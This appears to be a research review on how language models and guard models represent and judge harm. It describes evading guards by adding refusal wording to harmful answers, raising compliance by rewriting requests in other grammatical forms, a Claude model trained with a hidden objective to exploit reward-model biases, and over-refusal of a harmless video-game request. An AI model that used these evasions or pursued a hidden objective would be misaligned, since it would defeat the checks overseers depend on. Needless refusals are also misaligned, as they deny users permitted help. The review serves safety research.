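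Some of their other results make this a serious concern. The probes were 90% accurate on test data of the same kind, but only 65% accurate when the researchers combined them and tested them on harmful and harmless prompts from other collections. The highest-scoring words included "say", "top" and "stopped". A club's "confidential" recipe scored 0.81 as a sign of harm, and a chef's "cooking weapons" scored 0.92. Groups of similar probes matched the broader categories of harm no better than chance, so the small differences between probes may be mostly noise.

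*Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, an exploratory LessWrong post, gives more direct evidence of the problem. It also compared harmful prompts with Alpaca prompts, using checkpoints from throughout a model's training. Directions for seven kinds of harm had AUCs of about 0.9 even at the start, when the network had learned almost nothing. The early AUCs dropped to between 0.6 and 0.8 after a language model reworded the test prompts, so much of the original accuracy must have come from particular words. By the end of training, the directions also worked on the reworded prompts. They remained related but distinct, and the direction for privacy violations was the furthest from the rest.

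Shah and colleagues' own data suggest that models represent harm along more than one direction. After they removed each probe's direction from the activations, new probes were still about 87% accurate. Removing the main shared direction from Llama as it answered only raised the share of safe responses to 100 harmful prompts from 89% to 91%.

### What remains after removing general harm

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, tested whether the category-specific part of a direction has any effect of its own. They used better-matched prompts. In one pair, the first prompt asks for a plan for a hidden indoor operation to grow cannabis, and the second asks for the same plan for heirloom tomatoes. They computed a difference of means for each of 11 categories, and a general harm vector from pairs drawn from all the categories. They then removed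 the general vector's direction from each category's vector, as ablation removes a direction from an activation, which left the category's residual. For example, if the general direction is (1, 0), a fraud vector of (5, 1) leaves a residual of (0, 1), and a hate speech vector of (5, −1) leaves (0, −1).

They then repeated the reply-inversion test in three models, adding each category's residual to harmless requests and counting how many more of them the model called harmful. In all three, the largest effects came from two categories, adult content and "hate, harassment and violence". Child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy had small effects, and the other five categories, including fraud and malware, had little or none. The ranking was nearly the same in each model, with correlations from 0.89 to 0.97. The fraud residual therefore seems to represent mostly the topic, while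 the hate residual also represents a judgement of harm that the general direction does not include.

Park and colleagues rescaled the residuals so that the intervention was equally large for every category. This makes the categories comparable, but it can exaggerate a residual that is normally small. The experiment shows how these directions can affect a judgement, but it doesn't measure how much they contribute to it on real requests.

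It also gives further evidence that judging a request harmful is separate from declining it. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the hate residual raised the share of harmless requests that the model called harmful by 60.6 percentage points, but made it decline only 1.0% of them. The residual for illegal activity raised that share by 5.1 points, yet the model declined 7.1% of the requests.

The residuals had no general harm component at the layer where the researchers added them, but most increased the general harm signal in later layers more than random directions did. Later layers apparently turn some category-specific information into a general signal. Two directions at right angles in one layer can therefore still be part of the same computation, so the effective rank at a single layer isn't enough to determine how many concepts of harm a model uses.

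Language models may not represent refusal as a single direction either. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) reports several directions that affect refusal independently.

### Harm detectors built on activations

Companies often screen requests and answers with a guard model, a separate language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. If the main model already represents harm, reading its activations might work as well and use much less computation.

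Zhao and colleagues' version, Latent Guard, classifies a request by which of the two clusters it is closer to at the end of the instruction. They report that it performs about as well as, or better than, Llama Guard 3 8B, a widely used guard model. The largest difference was on one class of harmful requests that Qwen2 had failed to refuse, where Latent Guard was 75% accurate and Llama Guard was 17.8% accurate.

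*LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIREN, which uses every layer. At each layer, SIREN averages the activations over all the tokens in a text and trains a linear probe with an L1 penalty on its weights. It keeps the activation values with the largest weights and gives more importance to layers whose probes did well. A small neural network then combines these values to classify the text. Jiao and colleagues compared SIREN with guard models built from the same base models. The table gives F1 scores averaged over seven benchmarks.

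| Base model | SIREN | Guard model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 85.6 | 81.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 85.7 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 86.7 | 83.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.3 | 77.0 |

SIREN has only 14 million trainable parameters for the 4-billion-parameter model. Running it takes about a quarter of the computation that a guard model needs, because SIREN doesn't generate text.

This comparison favours SIREN, because Jiao and colleagues trained it on other examples from the same seven benchmarks. It could learn how each benchmark's annotators distinguish safe from unsafe content, while the guard models apply the rules their developers chose. The same advantage could explain why SIREN's errors were more evenly balanced between false alarms and misses. Jiao and colleagues suggest instead that language models acquire a universal concept of harm from their training text, but these results are consistent with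 both explanations.

A fairer test used a benchmark of other AI models' written reasoning, which SIREN had not trained on. SIREN again did better than the guard models, by an average of 11.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter versions. It also caught more harmful text than a specialised guard model when both judged an answer as it was being written, although SIREN had trained only on complete texts.

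Much of SIREN's accuracy comes from combining layers. In Qwen3 4B, the best single-layer probe used a layer in the middle of the network and scored about 79, lower than the guard model. A probe on the last layer did worse, presumably because that layer is specialized for predicting the next word.

Simple probes can be good enough when compute is limited. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that linear probes stopped about as many attempts to get information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as finetuned classifiers did, with almost no extra compute, when both were set to block only 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The test used a fixed set of attempts, so it doesn't show how well the probes would work against people who adapt to them. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google's best probes did better than language models used as classifiers,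 with less than a ten-thousandth of the compute.

The main weakness of these detectors is poor accuracy on unfamiliar data. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for malicious requests were over 98% accurate on the kind of data they had trained on, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets, which suggests that they had learned superficial patterns. SIREN's better results on new data may be due to its more varied training examples, though the two studies also used different detectors and tests. A detector's accuracy shows only that the model encodes information about harm, not that the model uses that information.

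### Safety concerns before the request is complete

All these detectors learn from examples labelled harmful or safe. The J-lens needs no such labels, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes safety concerns that appear in Claude's J-space while the model is still reading the user's message.

In one example, a user mentions taking the painkiller Tylenol and says that all the pain is gone. The dose is either 1,000 mg, which is standard, or 8,000 mg, which is dangerous. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens at the word "is" in the remark about the pain, well before the user asks for anything. The readout included "safe", "safely" and "maximum" for the smaller dose, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the larger one.

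This comparison is a good control for alarming words because the two messages differ only in a number. A detector based on words such as "weapon" would flag neither message, so the model must be using learned information about doses.

The researchers also ran the base version of the model, before the post-training that turns it into an assistant. Its readout was "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses. The base model then gave a similar answer, but it generally represented such concerns only once its own turn began. Post-training therefore seems to change when the model forms its reaction, perhaps more than it changes the reaction itself. The same pattern appeared in other messages that mention a hazard in passing, and in nine messages that mention a bereavement, where words such as "sorry" and "grief" appeared early. The researchers wrote these small sets of prompts to provoke a reaction,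 so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary conversations.

The base model could still have encoded the danger outside the J-space. The readouts also don't show whether Claude's answer depends on these early representations of danger. One could test this by swapping the representation of "unsafe" for that of "safe" while the model reads the message, then checking whether it still warns the user.

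## Reconstructing the standard behind a harm judgement

A harm score ranks requests, but two requests can get the same score for different reasons. To reconstruct a model's implicit standard, researchers have to find out which properties of a text count, how much each one counts, and how high the total must be before the model classifies the text as harmful.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a language model judges requests about opening locks. We start by collecting pairs of similar requests that get opposite verdicts, because almost any standard fits the clear cases. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) chose borderline prompts for much the same reason when they searched for features that cause refusals. Near the boundary, a small change in the right feature can flip the decision.

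Next we measure each request's score along the harmfulness direction, and use an SAE to list the features that differ between the two requests in each pair. Suppose three features account for the differences, and each is either present (1) or absent (0). The table shows how the harmful request in each pair differs from the harmless one.

| Pair | Practical steps | Bad intent | Alarming words | Harm score |
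|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| 2 | +1 | 0 | +1 | +3.5 |
| 3 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +4.5 |

Pair 1 gives practical steps a weight of 2. Pair 2 then leaves 1.5 for alarming words, and pair 3 leaves 3 for bad intent. A request with none of these features scores about 1. Scores also vary a little for other reasons, and the highest score with a "harmless" verdict is 3.4, while the lowest with a "harmful" verdict is 3.6. The reconstructed standard is therefore

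score = 1 + 2 × steps + 3 × intent + 1.5 × alarming words, and harmful if the score is above 3.5.

Three pairs like these always yield three weights, whether or not the model uses the criteria, so we should test the formula on verdicts that we did not use to fit it. Suppose it predicts 34 of 40 new verdicts correctly, compared with 28 for the best formula that leaves out alarming words and 24 for always answering "harmless". Alarming words would then help predict the verdicts, but the model might be using something else that tends to occur with them.

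To test this, we take a request that scores 4.5, with practical steps and alarming words but no bad intent, and ablate the feature for alarming words. The formula predicts that the score will fall to 3 and the verdict will change to "harmless". If the verdict does change, but stays the same when we instead ablate an unrelated feature of the same strength, the model uses the feature for alarming words. If the score falls but the verdict stays the same, the verdict depends on something other than this score.

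Now suppose the developer's written policy calls a request harmful if it states a bad intent or asks for practical steps, whatever its tone.

| Request contains | Written policy | Reconstructed standard |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming words only | Harmless | Harmless (2.5) |
| Practical steps only | Harmful | Harmless (3.0) |
| Practical steps and alarming words | Harmful | Harmful (4.5) |
| Bad intent only | Harmful | Harmful (4.0) |

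The model's judgements differ from the policy only on calm requests for practical steps. If all the requests for practical steps in an auditor's test set sounded alarming, the auditor would find perfect agreement and wrongly conclude that the model follows the policy.

Finally, we ask the model for its criteria. Its answer is that intent and practical steps matter and tone doesn't. This account fits the policy but not the model's verdicts. We can score it the same way as the formula, by having someone apply it to the 40 new requests and counting how many verdicts it predicts.

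### Reading the criteria of a reward model

Reward models are a convenient place to look for a standard because their output is already a score, r. They learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which an annotator chose one and rejected the other. Training minimises

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

where σ is the same function as in logistic regression. With scores of 3 and 1, the loss is about 0.13. Scores of 13 and 11 give the same loss, because only the difference matters. A reward model can therefore learn criteria and weights, but nothing in this training tells it where acceptable answers end and unacceptable ones begin.

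Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model whose weights anyone can read. They trained an SAE on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, discarded all the later layers, and computed the reward directly from the features:

r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₘzₘ.

Here zᵢ is the strength of feature i at the last token of the answer, and wᵢ is the feature's weight, which the model learned from about 80,000 preference pairs. GPT-4o then named the features. The table shows four of the examples.

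| Feature name | Weight (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +8.01 |
| Ethical considerations | +7.06 |
| Derogatory and offensive | −8.28 |
| Harmful actions and advice | −8.77 |

A feature's weight alone doesn't measure its importance, since a feature with a large weight may rarely be active. The list is also far from complete. In the largest version, up to 192 of about 65,000 features contribute to each score. The design doesn't seem to reduce overall accuracy. The largest version scored 73.6 on a reward model benchmark, compared with 72.5 for the best competitor in the comparison, although several competitors did better on the safety questions.

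Zhang and colleagues also multiplied the weight of one safety-related feature by a constant. Scores rose for the preferred answers to safety questions and barely changed elsewhere. Because the reward is a plain sum, changing one weight can affect only answers on which the feature is active. The result therefore shows that the feature is selective but doesn't test whether the feature is named correctly.

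Some of the names look doubtful. The texts that activate "ethical considerations" include a stock offer to answer further questions, and those that activate "derogatory and offensive" include advice on living under an alias.

A reward model that uses few features can still be hard to interpret. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) selected 256 SAE directions, half from features active more often on preferred answers and half from features active more often on rejected ones. With only 1,000 labelled examples, its reward model was more accurate than most of its competitors. But the 256 scores pass through a small neural network with a hidden layer, so no single weight gives the size of a direction's effect on the reward.

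### What annotators chose and what the model rewards

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, looked for safety criteria in two reward models of the ordinary kind, which they had trained on about 102,000 preference pairs. They trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the models' activations, and ranked the features by the size of

s = (h⁺ − h⁻)/(h⁺ + h⁻ + C),

where h⁺ and h⁻ are a feature's total strength over all the chosen and all the rejected answers, and C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features. The constant stops rare features from getting extreme scores. With h⁺ = 30, h⁻ = 10 and C = 10, for example, s is 0.4. GPT-4o rated how relevant the top features were to safety, and Shi and colleagues kept 32 with the highest rating. Those more active on chosen answers include data privacy, avoiding stereotypes and refusing to help with illegal acts. Those more active on rejected answers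 include insults and cybercrime.

Two features have the opposite sign to what their names suggest. The top-ranked one was more active on chosen answers, but its name describes content that promotes harm. Another was more active on rejected answers, although both GPT-4o and a human described it as avoiding harm and showing respect. In one example pair for this second feature, the annotator rejected an answer that refused, on safety grounds, to give tips for a video game. The feature may therefore respond to moralising refusals, whether or not the request deserves one.

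GPT-4o and human raters gave the same relevance rating to more than 80% of the 500 features checked. But they can agree that a feature concerns safety without knowing whether it marks safe or unsafe answers.

A more basic problem is that s depends on the annotators' choices, not on the reward model's scores. It describes what the annotators preferred in terms of features that the model encodes, and some of their choices are odd. In one pair, a user asks how to exploit someone's personal information without getting caught. The chosen answer starts to help, while the rejected one advises against it. In another pair, the chosen answer gives instructions for making an animation from a copyrighted cartoon, and the rejected one is a refusal. The first choice looks like a mistake, while the second is reasonable, though other annotators might disagree with it.

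Shi and colleagues used the 32 features to score how strongly each pair favours safety, then removed the lowest-scoring 4% and trained new reward models on the rest. Safety scores on a benchmark rose from 92.3 to 94.2 for the smaller model and from 94.9 to 96.5 for the larger. They describe this as removing noise, but for pairs like the one about the cartoon, it would partly replace the annotators' standard of safety with GPT-4o's.

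The features identify the pairs from which a reward model learns about safety. When the researchers reversed the labels on the highest-scoring 5% of pairs, a new version of the smaller model scored only 71.8 on safety, while its score on general conversation did not fall. The safety score barely changed when they reversed 5% of the labels at random, or when they reversed the labels on pairs that GPT-4o-mini had ranked directly.

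This experiment changes the training data, so it doesn't show whether the original model uses the features. Shi and colleagues tested that only in a small steering experiment, where they multiplied the strength of one feature by five. The feature responds to refusals and to the discouragement of violence. The scores of chosen answers rose by an average of 1.04 in 20 safety pairs and by 0.02 in 20 pairs about other subjects. The model can evidently use this feature, but the test covers only one of the 32 features.

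### A test against a known standard

Nobody knows the true standard of these reward models, so nobody can check whether the recovered criteria are right. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) chose the standard themselves, so they could check. They trained three small language models to write positive film reviews, using a published list that rates words from −4 to +4. The reward was the sum of the ratings in the text, divided by five and kept within fixed limits. They then passed the models' activations through SAEs and used probes to estimate the value of each word.

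The probes got the sign right for 76% to 82% of positive words and 84% to 92% of negative ones, but they recovered almost none of the ranking. The rank correlation between estimated and true ratings was at most 0.09, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In one model, the probe's estimate for "precious" was −0.81, while the word's rating in the list was 2.7.

The probes may have failed to read the exact ratings, or the models may never have learned them, since the estimates were worse for words the models rarely wrote. Either way, reconstructing a standard requires knowing both which properties count for or against a text and how much each one counts, and the second is much harder to determine.

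The same study reports at least 99.8% accuracy for probes that only had to separate good texts from bad ones by the standards of two other tasks. A language model wrote those texts as deliberately good or bad versions of the same passage, so the probes could have relied on differences in style.

### Several criteria behind one label

A classifier can give very different texts the same label. In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) developed ClassifSAE, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to separate the concepts behind one label. They train it together with a small second classifier, which learns to predict the language model's labels, correct or not, from only a few of the SAE's features. The features should therefore reflect the model's standard rather than the annotators'. A penalty discourages any feature from being active on more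 than 10% of the texts.

The researchers extracted 20 concepts from each of seven language models on each of four tasks, including recognising offensive tweets. In a model that sorts news by subject, for example, they found one concept for technology companies and another for cybersecurity and spam.

Rebuilding the activations from the 20 concepts alone left the models' verdicts unchanged on 96% to 98% of texts, averaged over the tasks. Removing a single concept changed the verdict on 10% to 18% of the texts where it was active. In most of the models, a rival method found concepts with larger effects, up to 34%, but each was active on about half of all texts, which makes it hard to say what any of them stands for.

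These results fit a standard with several overlapping criteria, where a text usually meets more than one. They don't show how many criteria there are, because Le Bail and colleagues set the number at 20 in advance. As with any dictionary, a different set of concepts might also reproduce the verdicts.

### Guard models that reward refusals

A reconstructed standard is most useful when it contains a criterion that nobody intended. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found one in guard models. An answer can contain both a refusal and harmful content, so refusal wording should not by itself make an answer count as safe. In the training data, however, answers with such wording are nearly always labelled safe. In WildGuardMix, a widely used dataset, all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests are labelled "unharmful". In another dataset, GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals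 are labelled "harmful". This is probably because dataset builders often get safe answers from models that refuse and harmful answers from models that don't.

Feng and colleagues added refusal wording to harmful answers and changed nothing else. As a control, they added sentences that were not refusals. The table shows how many of 282 harmful answers a guard first classified as harmful and then as harmless after at least one of three such additions.

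| Guard model | Training data | Refusal wording | Other sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Aegis2 includes 5,200 added safe answers that do more than refuse, for example by explaining the danger or suggesting an alternative. The guards trained on it barely reacted to refusal wording. They also differ from the other guards in other respects, so the comparison doesn't prove that the data caused this, but the result is what one would expect if it did.

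Misclassifying the altered answers as real refusals seems to explain only part of refusal wording's effect on these guards' harm verdicts. Feng and colleagues could check this because five of the nine guards in the study also predict whether an answer is a refusal. When added wording changed the harm verdict, it also changed the refusal prediction in only 19% to 66% of cases, depending on the guard.

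An intervention supports this. In seven guards, the researchers switched off between 0.7% and 8.6% of the neurons and attention heads (the components that move information between positions). The average failure rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, while the guards' ability to recognise real refusals hardly changed.

WildGuardMix also supplied some of the preference pairs for Shi and colleagues' reward models. One criterion they list is refusing to help with illegal acts, but the feature behind it may partly represent the same shortcut, a preference for answers that sound like refusals. One could test this by adding refusal wording to harmful answers and checking whether their rewards rise.

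The weight of such a criterion can also depend on the texts being judged. WildGuard's failure rate was 37.7% on one test set and 54.8% on another. *Shortcut Learning in Safety* (Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues) reports that guard models often rely on particular keywords, and that their accuracy falls sharply when the keywords are distributed differently. A standard reconstructed from one dataset could miss this reliance if a keyword and real harm always occur together in that dataset.

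### Refusals that depend on grammar

Klerings and colleagues tested whether models refuse harmful requests less often when the grammar changes but the meaning does not. They rewrote each of 100 harmful commands in seven other ways, varying the mood, tense and voice. For each form, they measured the share of requests that a model complied with at least once in ten attempts. Across the 16 models tested, this share was between 15 and 71 percentage points higher for the form the model handled worst than for the original commands.

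WildGuard labelled each answer as compliance or refusal, which is a concern because its labels are overly influenced by refusal wording. However, a person agreed with its labels on 92% of 120 answers. In nearly all the other cases, WildGuard labelled an answer a refusal and the person labelled it compliance, so the true compliance rates may be higher.

The models' internal reading of harm did not seem to change in the same way. Probes trained on commands distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones with about 70% accuracy, and did about as well on the other grammatical forms. This accuracy is only moderate, so the harm signal could still weaken on particular requests. But if the signal is roughly stable, grammar affects the decision to refuse more than the judgement of harm. A correct reconstruction based on a model's refusals would then include grammar among the criteria, while a correct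 one based on its harm scores would not.

In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers found an SAE feature whose automatic name refers to imperative verbs. They treat such names only as rough guides and rely on interventions. Amplifying the feature made the model refuse all the harmful requests not phrased as commands that it had previously answered, compared with an average of 18% for three random features. It also made the model refuse about half to two-thirds of the requests that merely sounded harmful. The decision to refuse seems to combine a signal for harm with a signal for commands.

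This criterion, too, probably comes from the training data. In three public collections of training prompts, 59% to 87% of prompts end in a command, depending on the collection and the stage of training. When Klerings and colleagues trained a model on safety examples in varied grammatical forms, its compliance rate for the worst form fell from 85% to 8%. But its compliance rate for plain commands rose from 0% to 23%, perhaps because fewer safety examples now took that form.

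### Stated and operative principles

The J-lens can hint that a model follows a standard it doesn't state. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies it to the version of Claude that secretly exploits the supposed biases of reward models. At the start of the model's answers, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the 25 highest-ranked words, even for arithmetic questions. They never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective. The two words suggest the standard's subject but not its criteria.

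The same study introduces counterfactual reflection training, which tests whether teaching a model to state principles changes how it acts. The researchers trained the model to state ethical principles when it was interrupted in certain situations and asked to reflect. Its behaviour in those situations also improved when nobody interrupted, although they had not trained it on how to act then. Words such as "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in its J-space in the uninterrupted situations, and ablating them largely reversed the improvement.

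Betley and colleagues had found an effect in the other direction. Their models learned a tendency from examples and could then describe it. Both results make sense if a model's statements and actions draw partly on the same representations. If so, training a model to state a written policy might bring the standard it applies closer to that policy.

However, the experiment doesn't show that a model's existing statements describe its existing standard, because the training changed both the statements and the behaviour. Learning to explain a method also doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. Claude learned to explain how to carry the 1, but this did not make it add that way. The experiment and the addition example may differ in whether the judgement passes through the J-space, which the researchers caution a sufficiently practised behaviour could bypass. A guard model has practised a single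 judgement on tens of thousands of labelled texts, so its verdicts could well be automatic, and training it to recite a policy might change only the recitation. One could test this by reconstructing the guard's standard before and after such training and checking whether the weights had changed.
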